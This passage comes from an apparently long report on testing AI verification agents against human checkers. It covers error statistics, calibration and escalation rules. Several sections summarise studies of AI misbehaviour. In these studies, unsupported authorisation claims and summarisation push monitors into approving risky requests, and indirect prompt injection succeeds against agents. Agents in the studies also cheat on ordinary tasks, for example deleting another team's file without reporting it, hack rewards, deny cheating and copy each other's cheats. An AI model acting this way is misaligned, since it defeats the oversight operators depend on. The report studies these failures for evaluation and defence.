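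Ordinary processing can remove the label even without an attacker. When Hu had models summarise marked notes, 10–13% of the summaries stated the authorisation as fact. When models compressed the notes for long-term memory, 36–90% of the compressed notes did so, depending on the model. Adding a summary step and a memory step before the monitor raised its approval rate for risky requests from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%.

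Even when the label survived, the three monitors in that experiment refused between 47% and 100% of *safe* requests, compared with none without it. A better summariser kept the wording in 98% of cases, but the monitors still approved 43–48% of the risky requests. In typical summaries, the authorisation had become the main statement and the caveat had moved to the end. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims solved the problem for some models but made others refuse legitimate requests.

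Hu recommends storing the status as a separate data field attached to the claim, so that it can't be reworded in a summary. He did not build such a system, and most of his monitors were small, older models, so his rates are a poor guide to current models. An operator can still look for the failure by tracing each claim in a finished file back to the tool result that supports it. If a claim traces back only to the applicant's own statement, nobody verified it.

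### Deception by the party being checked

An applicant often controls much of the evidence about her own business, so an agent can confirm that the evidence is consistent without learning whether any of it is true. A fraudster can publish a website for a company that doesn't exist, and an agent will find that the name, address and phone number all match the application, because the same person wrote both. A forged licence or invoice adds another match.

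The check therefore needs something the applicant doesn't control, such as an official register or a photograph taken by somebody else. To verify merchants and prevent subsidy fraud, Kuaishou uses place records that it maintains with the help of dashcam images. A fraudster could still put up a false shop sign, but that takes more effort than making a false website. Fraudsters also reuse material. The Google Maps scammers sometimes registered hundreds of listings at one address. An agent that sees one application at a time can't detect this, but its operator can count how often an address, phone number or document template appears.

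An unsupported claim of authorisation is sometimes enough to make an agent approve a request it should refuse. Hu added such a claim to requests from two existing safety tests. Averaged over nine models, approval of harmful requests rose from 16% to 30% in one test, and approval of unsafe agent actions rose from 53% to 74% in the other. Hu tested only written claims, so these figures can't be applied to forged documents or fake websites.

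A deceiver can also target the model directly through *indirect prompt injection*, in which a web page or document contains instructions that the agent may follow as if they came from its operator. A human reader might never see these instructions or would find them odd. The AI security company Gray Swan tests for this in its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in "94.3% of 15 attempts", while Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant.

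The 94.3% figure probably means that at least one of 15 attempts worked in 94.3% of the attack scenarios, since no whole number of successes out of 15 gives that percentage. If so, the risk from a single attempt could be much lower. If each attempt independently had a one-in-six chance of fooling the agent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 94% of the time. Fraudsters can often resubmit an application, so limiting resubmissions reduces the risk.

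An operator may notice text planted to manipulate an agent when the agent skips its usual steps after opening a document, or when its conclusion repeats the document's wording. Fixed steps and a separate decision-maker, like those Amazon and Meta use, make such text less likely to change the outcome, but they don't help if the agent has already recorded false evidence.

### Agents that cheat

Agents can also take forbidden shortcuts without being encouraged to. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker of how often models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

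OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These estimates are rough because there were only 25 scenarios, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, so a company choosing a model for unsupervised checks has good reason to look at these results.

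The cheating rates don't predict how many place checks will go wrong. An agent can follow every instruction and still rely on an outdated website, and a model that cheats on storage tasks may have little reason to cheat on closure reports. The rates also don't measure resistance to planted text. Google's newest models did well on a test of that resistance but cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

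*Reward Hacking Benchmark* is closer to checking work, since the shortcuts it measures include skipping verification steps. Across 13 models, the rate of taking shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, so questioning an agent about its own work is a weak safeguard.

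Cheating depends partly on what the agent believes will pass. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. A verification team creates a similar incentive when its software closes any case that lists three sources. An agent can satisfy that rule without doing the check by listing links that don't open or pages that don't mention the café.

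### Why one model's errors come together

If each member of a review team gets 5% of cases wrong, for unrelated reasons, the team will make about 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the total will seldom be far from that. An agent with the same error rate may stray much further from 50, because it can repeat a mistake in every case that triggers the same weakness. If it reads "closed for renovation" as closed for good, it will do so in every town. Meta's agent had this kind of weakness with accounts whose ads had changed.

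The standard deviation of the number of errors, a measure of how much the total varies, is

√(n × e × (1 − e) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where n is the number of cases, e is the error rate and ρ is the average correlation between errors in any two cases. For 1,000 cases and a 5% error rate, it is about 7 when errors are unrelated. With a correlation of only 0.05, it is about 49. The average is still 50 errors, but a bad batch could have 150, perhaps after a popular website changes its layout. (These figures are invented.)

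Copies of one model share tendencies, so running an agent again mostly removes mistakes that vary from run to run. Human reviewers can also make the same mistakes as each other, since they follow the same instructions and may look at the same outdated photograph. But their habits and knowledge differ, and one of them may mention an odd pattern to a colleague.

A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers each have error rate e, and c is the correlation between their errors on the same case, the share of cases where both are wrong is e² + c × e × (1 − e). With 5% error rates, that share is 0.25% if the errors are uncorrelated and 3.1% if the correlation is 0.6. Even if a person resolved every disagreement correctly, adding the second checker would remove only 38% of the first checker's errors at a correlation of 0.6, compared with 95%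 at zero correlation.

Buying the second model from another developer doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first model's. In the cases from Min and colleagues where only the type of source revealed that the source was incomplete, Qwen was right 24.7% of the time with the plain prompt, Claude 13.1% and Gemma never. Even if Qwen and Claude were never right about the same case, all three gave the same wrong answer at least 62% of the time, and a majority vote would have confirmed it.

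Agents become even more alike when they read one another's work. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected one. A second agent should therefore reach its own conclusion before seeing the first agent's.

A second model helps most when it gets evidence the first agent lacked. In Advani's study, adding the best transcript-reading judge to the classifier raised the score only from 0.834 to 0.855, since the judge could not look at the database. For a closure report, a second model is likely to add little by rereading the first one's notes, but it could change the answer if it finds a newer photograph.

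## Testing the agent against the manual process

A company has to measure its own checkers' error rate before it can judge an agent. An agent that gets 4% of cases wrong is better than checkers who get 6% wrong, but worse than checkers who get 2% wrong.

### Measuring the checkers

The company draws a random sample of recently finished cases and finds the right answer to each by a more reliable method than the original check. For a café, this may be a phone call or a visit. For a loan or benefit application, it is usually a ruling by a senior expert who has the whole file. Phone calls often settle only some of the cases, so somebody has to visit the cafés that don't answer. Dropping those cases would remove the hardest ones and make both the checkers and the agent look better than they are. The new check also has to follow soon after the original, because a café that was open in March may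 have closed by June.

Experts also disagree with each other, and *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of software built around language models, has a good procedure for handling this. Two reviewers labelled each item without seeing each other's answers, and a third settled every disagreement after reading both sets of reasons. The reviewers tested their guidelines on six systems, froze the wording, and then reviewed all 40 systems from scratch.

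The trial round is useful because many apparent errors are disagreements about a definition. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, trained evaluators recorded whether articles shared their data, and an audit corrected roughly a third of the labels it examined, largely because people had understood "data sharing" differently. Similarly, if a café now opens only for private parties, the company has to define "closed" before anyone can say whether a checker was right to mark it as closed.

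Double-checking also shows how often checkers agree, but the raw figure is flattering when problems are rare, as it was for Meta's outsourced reviewers. Suppose two checkers each review the same 100 applications. Both accept 94, both refuse one, and they split on five, so that one checker has refused four in total and the other three. (These counts are invented.) They agree on 95% of cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

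kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.9324, so kappa is only 0.26, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* prefers another statistic, Gwet's AC1, because when almost every case falls into one class, kappa can be low despite near-perfect agreement. AC1 for these two checkers is 0.95. For a company trying to catch bad applications, kappa's lower figure is closer to the truth, because the checkers refused six applications between them and agreed on only one. It makes sense to report that count alongside either statistic.

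The company should record handling time separately for each type of case. An agent will probably close the quick cases and leave the slow ones, so the overall average is a poor estimate of how long the remaining cases will take.

### Why past decisions are a poor answer key

Testing the agent against an archive of past decisions is much cheaper than finding ground truth, but the archive contains the checkers' mistakes. Suppose an archive has 1,000 accept-or-reject decisions, of which 50 are wrong. The agent gets 40 cases wrong, including 20 that the checkers also got wrong. Scoring against the archive counts those 20 shared mistakes as correct, but it penalizes the agent for its other 20 mistakes and for the 30 cases where it was right and the checkers were wrong. The agent scores 95%, although its true accuracy is 96%. A perfect agent would also score 95%, and an agent that copied every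 archived decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

Human mistakes can cause a large share of the disagreements between an agent and the manual process, so a company can't assume that either is usually right. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a model separately decided which permissions a software agent needed. They disagreed on 20 of 60 records. A review found that the person was wrong in ten of these and the model in eight, while two were ambiguous. On a vaguer question, how sensitive each record was, the person was right in 17 of 24 disagreements.

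Many of the cases where an agent disagrees with human reviewers are also hard for people. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* compared an AI system with expert reviewers of medical literature. For 61% of the system's data-extraction errors, the human reviewers had also disagreed with each other.

An expert can re-judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) did this for two sets of texts that people had labelled for made-up content, and the models' accuracy rose on both. But when a company re-judges only the disagreements between its agent and the archive, the agent's score can't go down, because any mistake they share still counts as correct. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore added a control sample of cases that both of its models had apparently got right.

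Such a sample can reveal many errors. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two models judged whether AI tutors had given in to students' mistaken beliefs. People checked 100 random cases where the models agreed and overturned ten. In the invented archive above, the agent and the checkers agree on 950 cases, 20 of them wrongly. A random sample of 190, one fifth of the 950, would contain about four of these errors, and multiplying by five would give an estimate of about 20.

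A person should do the re-judging. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, had a second model re-judge 40 items, and it agreed with the first model every time. The paper counts this as agreement, not verification, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

### Building a test set that resembles the real work

Precision depends on the share of cases that are bad, so a test set with a different share than the real caseload gives a misleading precision figure. The table shows an agent with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of good cases.

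| In 1,000 cases | Half are bad | 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 500 | 20 |
| Bad cases flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Good cases wrongly flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | 95% | 27% |

A company that tests the agent on an equal mix of good and bad applications will expect about one flag in twenty to be a false alarm. But if only 2% of live applications are bad, nearly three in four flags will be false alarms.

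A random sample of live cases reflects the actual mix but contains few bad cases, about ten in a sample of 500 at 2% prevalence. If the agent catches nine of the ten, its measured recall is 90%, but the true figure could be between about 60% and 98%. Using two samples is more efficient. The company can estimate prevalence and the false-alarm rate from the random sample, and recall from an extra sample of archived, confirmed bad cases. It can then calculate live precision from these three numbers. The recall estimate will probably be too high, because the archive contains only bad cases that somebody caught.

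The mix of case types in a test needs similar care. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, tested a Portuguese system that compares claims for home energy improvements with invoices and other documents. Their 200 test cases were spread evenly across types of improvement. An even spread is good for finding weak spots, but average accuracy across the test can differ from accuracy on live cases. In an invented example, an agent is right about 98% of window claims, which make up nine-tenths of the work, and 80% of solar claims, which make up the rest. A test split evenly between the two would give 89%, while live accuracy would be 96%. Weighting the accuracy for each type by its share of live cases corrects the average.

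The test should include cases with thin records. *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tested agents in simulated public services, warns that an agent's good behaviour with full files does not show that it will behave well when they are nearly empty.

Finally, the company has to keep the test cases separate from those it uses to improve the agent's instructions. *READY or Not* (2026) sets the agent's confidence cut-off on one group of cases, freezes it, and then tests the agent on 375 others. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its reliability meets the requirement.

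### How much a small test can establish

A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula for a success rate p measured on n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

This works badly for small tests of accurate agents. If the agent gets every case right, p is 1 and the interval shrinks to nothing, as though 20 correct answers proved perfection. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that with 100 cases, these "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly toward 50%:

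(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports this choice. In its simulations of tests with 15 to 100 cases, Wilson intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a common version of the textbook method.

When a test finds no errors, a simpler calculation gives the highest plausible error rate. If the true rate is e, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. After forty clean cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%.

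### A marketplace's seller appeals

In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026), the last two of whom work at Amazon, tested an agent on appeals from sellers penalised by an online marketplace, for instance for selling expired food. In the manual process, a reviewer called a Maker screens each appeal, and a more senior Checker re-examines those the Maker rejects. Checkers often overturn a rejection because they have done something the Maker did not, such as confirming an invoice with the supplier. A model given only the Maker's file may make up a plausible reason for the Checker's decision.

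To avoid this, the agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, ties its conclusions to specific checks. It finds the 20 most similar past appeals, narrows them to five, and looks up which checks settled them. It then searches the new file for evidence of those checks. If evidence for a critical check is missing, it requests more information instead of deciding.

An initial test used about 27 past appeals. The full system scored 95.8%, a simpler version that could ask for more information but did not use past cases scored 87.5%, and the model alone scored 70.8%. These scores match 23, 21 and 17 correct out of 24, so only two appeals separate the best two systems. The test appeals were also unrepresentative, since checkers had overturned the rejection in 19 of the 27 (70%), compared with 48 of 136 (35%) in the live trial that followed.

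The live trial began in January 2026. The published precision and recall figures imply these results:

| Reference answer | Agent reinstates | Agent rejects | Agent asks for more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstate the seller | 47 | 1 | 0 |
| Reject the appeal | 0 | 84 | 3 |
| More information needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent matched the reference in 132 of 136 cases, or 97.1%, with a Wilson interval of about 93% to 99%. The abstract gives 96.3%, which is 131 of 136. Checkers can only approve or reject, so the one case in the bottom row has no matching Checker decision. Counting it as a mismatch would give the abstract's figure.

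Du and colleagues attribute the four mismatches to the agent's lack of internal tools that Checkers had used, such as physical checks of warehouse bins, rather than to faulty reasoning. They write that the agent rightly asked for more information. That explanation fits three of the cases. In the fourth, the agent rejected a seller whom the Checker reinstated, which is a false rejection by the study's own standard.

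The study emphasises that all 47 of the agent's approvals were correct. This is encouraging, but the false-approval rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 60 wrongly reinstated sellers per 1,000 approvals. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 approvals without an error. The study also uses the Checker's decision as ground truth throughout, so a forged invoice that fooled both the agent and the Checker would count as a correct approval. A Maker had already rejected every one of these appeals, so the results don't carry over to new seller applications.

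### Loan applications that were too costly to score in full

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank, an Austrian bank. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 turns the bank's lending policy into separate rules and then checks each loan application against each rule. The policy allows 16 kinds of exception, which account managers must flag in the application.

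The agent checked 11 real applications against 36 rules, for a total of 396 checks. It classified 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions, 38 as non-compliant and 25 as missing information, and referred the other two for manual review. It found 11 of the 13 exceptions the bank already knew about. In one of the two misses, the agent identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned it. In the other, it failed to flag missing covenants (conditions the borrower must keep to) because the file listed some from an earlier loan and it couldn't determine which loan they belonged to.

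Voboril and an expert examined only selected findings, because classifying every one as right or wrong would have taken a lot of expert time. They confirmed several real problems that manual review had overlooked, including missing collateral, and also found false alarms. The agent can therefore find things people miss, but its precision is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 79 exceptions and violations it reported were real. Its recall is also uncertain. The agent found 11 of the 13 known exceptions, which gives a confidence interval of 58% to 96%, and those 13 clearly weren't all the exceptions there were.

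Checking a random sample would have taken less work than full scoring and been more informative than selected examples. An expert could have checked 40 of the 79 reported problems and 60 of the 290 compliant findings. Even if all 60 compliant findings had been right, up to about 5% of the 290, or 14, could still have been wrong. The real uncertainty would be larger, because a single confusing application can cause errors under several rules. With only 11 applications, adding more applications would reduce this uncertainty more than adding more rules.

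### Setting the margin in advance

Most companies would accept an agent that was slightly worse than their checkers if it was much cheaper. They can use a *non-inferiority test* to check whether the agent is worse by less than a fixed margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The company sets the margin before seeing any results, because afterwards it could always choose one that the agent meets. It then calculates a 95% interval for the agent's error rate minus the checkers', and the agent passes only if the whole interval is below the margin. With a margin of two percentage points, an agent with an interval from −1 to 1.5 points passes, but one with an interval from −1 to 3 points fails.

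An agent may be worse than the checkers even when the difference is not statistically significant, though many people take such a result to mean that the agent is as good. *MemStrata* (2026) gives an example. The study replaced the model in a question-answering system and gave the new one the same evidence. The new model, Muse Spark 1.3, answered 240 of 269 questions correctly, against 246 for the old one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.31), but the new model could plausibly have been as much as 5.4 percentage points worse. It failed because the margin was three points. Another model, GLM 5.3 flash, passed with 462 of 500 correct, against the old model's 463.

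When the agent and the checkers handle the same cases, the number needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × d ÷ m²,

where m is the margin and d is the share of cases that exactly one of them gets right. This gives an agent that is truly as good as the checkers an 80% chance of passing. If d is 8% and the margin is two points, the test needs about 1,570 cases. A one-point margin needs four times as many. False approvals and false rejections usually deserve separate margins.

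*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-cancer screening trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan. AI and one radiologist together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04) and also passed the trial's test, although it might miss up to 7% of the cancers that two radiologists would find. The trial counted cancers found rather than agreement with radiologists, so a tumour that the radiologists missed could still count as a correct finding by the AI.

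For some judgments, no visit or test can supply ground truth. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a non-inferiority test for these. It takes at least three human answers to each item, replaces one at random with the model's answer, and measures whether the panel agrees less than before. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and about 100 items were often enough. Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each model raised the passes to 95, but also gave each model more chances to pass by luck. The test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with people, so a phone call is better when it would settle the case.

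### Repeating the runs

The same agent can decide the same case differently from one run to the next. Developers often set a model's *temperature* to zero, which should make it always choose the most probable next word, but this doesn't remove the variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with identical inputs and zero temperature. Its verdict varied on ten of the 50 prompts. The overall winner was the same every time, which is enough for ranking chatbots, but a café owner whose listing depends on a single run could get a different decision on another run.

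In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on 15 models five times on each of a set of research and customer-service tasks. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents also did worse when the instructions were paraphrased.

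Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set a minimum consistency before they let an agent do real work. Running the same 200 cases five times measures how much the agent varies, but the uncertainty about its accuracy still depends mainly on the 200 cases, so the five runs are not equivalent to testing 1,000 different cases.

### The shadow run

In a *shadow run*, the agent handles live cases alongside the checkers, and the company records the agent's decisions without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses. They expose problems that a prepared test set can miss, such as a website that blocks the agent or a new document format.

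*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of software that watches an agent for made-up content. On the first day, the software raised a false alarm over star ratings because about ten data sources repeated the same rating text. In live use, this would have happened every day. The developers fixed it within hours, and the software then ran for 26 days without an alarm. This is good evidence against frequent false alarms, but it gives little indication of whether the software would catch a real problem.

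Checkers must not see the agent's answers during the run. In another Portuguese funding programme, Marques and colleagues compared AI summaries of companies' applications with the reviewers' own. The similarity score was 0.77 out of 1 on 50 past applications that people had reviewed without AI, and 0.99 on 11 new ones that reviewers assessed with the AI tool. Reviewers who simply kept the AI's text would produce the same increase, though Marques and colleagues treat it as an improvement in alignment.

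The length of the run depends on how rare the problems are. If 2% of cases are bad, a company needs about 5,000 live cases to see 100 bad ones. As with the archive, it can establish the correct answer for every case where the agent and the manual process disagree, and for a random sample of those where they agree.

### Benchmarks and new model versions

A high benchmark score shows that a model does well on the benchmark's cases, which have their own prevalence, evidence and consequences of error. Relying on the score can even lead to choosing the wrong model. *Read and Ignore* ranked ten models by how much work they produced, but chose one of the least productive because none of its files contradicted the official records or contained boilerplate. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, likewise has organisations build tests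 around their own objectives.

A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how well passages answered search queries, without changing the instructions. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset. With a different set of instructions, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. An upgrade can also introduce new mistakes even when average agreement improves. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it got wrong 5.7% of the grades that version 3.1 had got right.

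In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for ways to predict which correct answers would become wrong after a model update. In their tests on small open models, no single warning sign worked for every task and update. A company therefore has to rerun the full test set after an update, rather than only the cases that look risky.

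A model's behaviour may also change without an announced update. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), the code Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database task passed every test one day, but the code it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests the provider may have changed the model without notice, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the result. Repeated runs on each day would have helped distinguish the two.

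The company can compare a new version of the agent with the old one by running both on the same cases and applying the non-inferiority test to the difference in their results. For agents that search the web, this works best with saved copies of what each tool returned, because otherwise a change in a website can be mistaken for a change in the model. The new version may request pages that the old one never opened, so some cases will still need live searches and rechecked ground truth.

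## Choosing which cases go to a person

An agent that closes cases alone needs a rule for when to pass one to a person. The usual method is *selective prediction*. Software estimates the chance that the agent is wrong on each case, automatically clears cases where that estimate is below a cut-off, and escalates the rest. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) traces the idea to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. By 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv had brought the error rate on a well-known image-recognition test close to zero by having the model skip the images it was likely to get wrong.

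### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a map company receives 10,000 place checks a month. (All figures here are invented.) The agent has a 1% chance of being wrong on each of 7,000 checks, 5% on each of 2,000 and 20% on each of 1,000, so it makes 70 + 100 + 200 = 370 errors if it decides everything. A review takes 100 seconds, which costs $0.56 at $20 an hour. An error costs $50, including rework. Reviewers catch 80% of the agent's errors in the cases they see, a rate the company has to measure.

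| Cases escalated | Automation rate | Errors left | Residual error rate | Cost of reviews and remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 370 | 3.7% | $18,500 |
| The 1,000 riskiest | 90% | 210 | 2.1% | $11,100 |
| The 3,000 riskiest | 70% | 130 | 1.3% | $8,200 |
| All | 0% | 74 | 0.7% | $9,300 |

The residual error rate barely rises at first as more cases are automated, then climbs steeply. Automating the first 70% of cases adds 56 errors, while automating the last 10% adds 160.

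The cheapest row follows from a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, c the share of such errors that a reviewer catches, L the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. Leaving the case alone costs p × L on average. Reviewing it costs r, plus p × (1 − c) × L for the errors the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

p × c × L > r.

With these figures, the cut-off is a 0.56 ÷ (0.8 × 50), or about 1.4%, chance of error. A review saves an average of $8 on a case with a 20% chance of error and $2 on one with a 5% chance. At a 1% chance it saves only $0.40, less than the $0.56 it costs. The company should therefore escalate the 3,000 cases above the cut-off, which reduces errors from 370 to 130.

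The rule leaves out the cost of reviewers mistakenly reversing correct decisions. If they reversed only 0.5% of the agent's correct decisions, each review would add about $0.25 in new errors on average, and the cut-off would rise to 2%.

The answer also depends heavily on the cost of an error, which is usually a rough estimate. Above about $69 per error, reviewing all 10,000 cases would save money. The cut-off can differ for the two kinds of error because their costs differ. If wrongly marking an open café as closed costs $200, the company should escalate any closure with more than a 0.35% chance of being wrong. If leaving a closed café on the map costs $10, it should escalate the refusal of a closure report only when the chance of error is above about 7%.

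*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who is always right, which would put the cut-off here at 1.1%. The researchers also tested whether models apply such a rule themselves, by telling eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asking each whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. When the models were told that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning, but Qwen3.5-9B's barely changed without extended reasoning. Ordinary code makes this comparison correctly every time, so the agent should supply evidence about its chance of error and leave software to apply the cut-off.

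### Stated confidence

In practice, the company has to estimate how likely the agent is to be wrong on each case. The easiest way is to ask the agent how confident it is. For the cost rule to work, that confidence has to be *calibrated*, meaning that the agent is right in about 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence. A common measure of this is the *expected calibration error*, which groups cases by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size.

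Besides being calibrated, the agent's confidence estimates must *discriminate*, or give correct decisions higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent that put its chance of error at 3.7% on every one of the 10,000 cases would be perfectly calibrated, but the company could not tell which decisions were more likely to be wrong. It would have to review everything, at a cost of $9,300 instead of $8,200. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 if the scores are random.

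*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), found that coding agents overestimated how often solutions worked and were poor at telling working solutions from failed ones. After an agent had attempted each of 100 software tasks, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the solution worked. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, but its average estimate was 73%. The corresponding figures were 22% and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5. AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separated working solutions from failed ones, was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

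Web research is closer to a place check, and the results are better. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on three sets of very hard questions and had them state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. The stated confidence was still far too high, averaging 65% when only about 38% of the answers were right, and the calibration error was 0.34. Halfway through a run, AUROC was no higher than 0.60, largely because the agents kept switching lines of search. Software should therefore use an agent's confidence only after the agent has finished.

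Using search may make a model more confident in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model with and without tools on questions it got wrong either way. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in the wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 95% after it was trained to use it. On mathematics problems, training it to run code lowered the figure from 97% to 87%. The researchers attribute the difference to search results being noisy, while code returns a definite result.

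Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. A company therefore can't assume that a newer model will be better at picking out its own mistakes.

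*Recalibration* corrects stated confidence that is too high. The company groups labelled cases by stated confidence and replaces each group's figure with its observed error rate. If the agent is wrong on 5% of the cases where it states 99% confidence, those cases are assigned a 5% error rate. This makes stated confidence usable in the cost rule. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also advises against treating stated confidence as a probability without recalibration. But recalibration can't improve a poor ranking of cases. Kaddour and colleagues cut GPT's calibration error to 0.01 this way, but its AUROC would have stayed at 0.58.

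### Other signs of a likely error

Running the agent several times and counting how often its answers agree gives an estimate of reliability that doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared six scores on tasks such as question answering and extracting names from text. Agreement among ten answers was best at separating wrong answers from right ones on seven of eight datasets, with an AUROC of up to 0.82. For the web-research agents, however, stated confidence generally beat agreement across eight runs and took an eighth of the computation.

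A separate judge can look for faults in the finished case. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of checking whether the work was correct. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks this could be chance, while GPT's confidence fell for good and bad work alike. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 a task, against $0.23 for an ordinary review. Place checks are shorter than coding tasks, but a judge at that price would cost almost as much as the human review in the invented example.

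Agreement between different models can be misleading too. Before any work began, the three models in that study predicted whether an attempt at each task would succeed. They agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a content-moderation model is wrong by combining the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, its stated confidence, and whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. In a test on about 900 text decisions by GPT-4o mini, 150 of them wrong, the best single signal sent 331 cases to reviewers and the combination sent 148. The published scores imply that the single signal caught 117 errors and the combination 105, so reviewers would find nearly as many errors in less than half the cases.

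The study reports that the cost fell from $132 to $38, but its formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts the cost of each one caught, which counts errors twice. If errors are counted once, the combined method costs roughly $120, barely less than the $127 cost of never escalating. The saving is small because a review in this study costs 64% as much as an error, so it saves money only when the model is more likely wrong than right. The ranking did improve, and that improvement would be worth much more to a company whose errors cost ninety times as much as a review, as in the place-check example. Training the predictor requires labelled cases, and on a second dataset, of videos, it saved nothing for some models.

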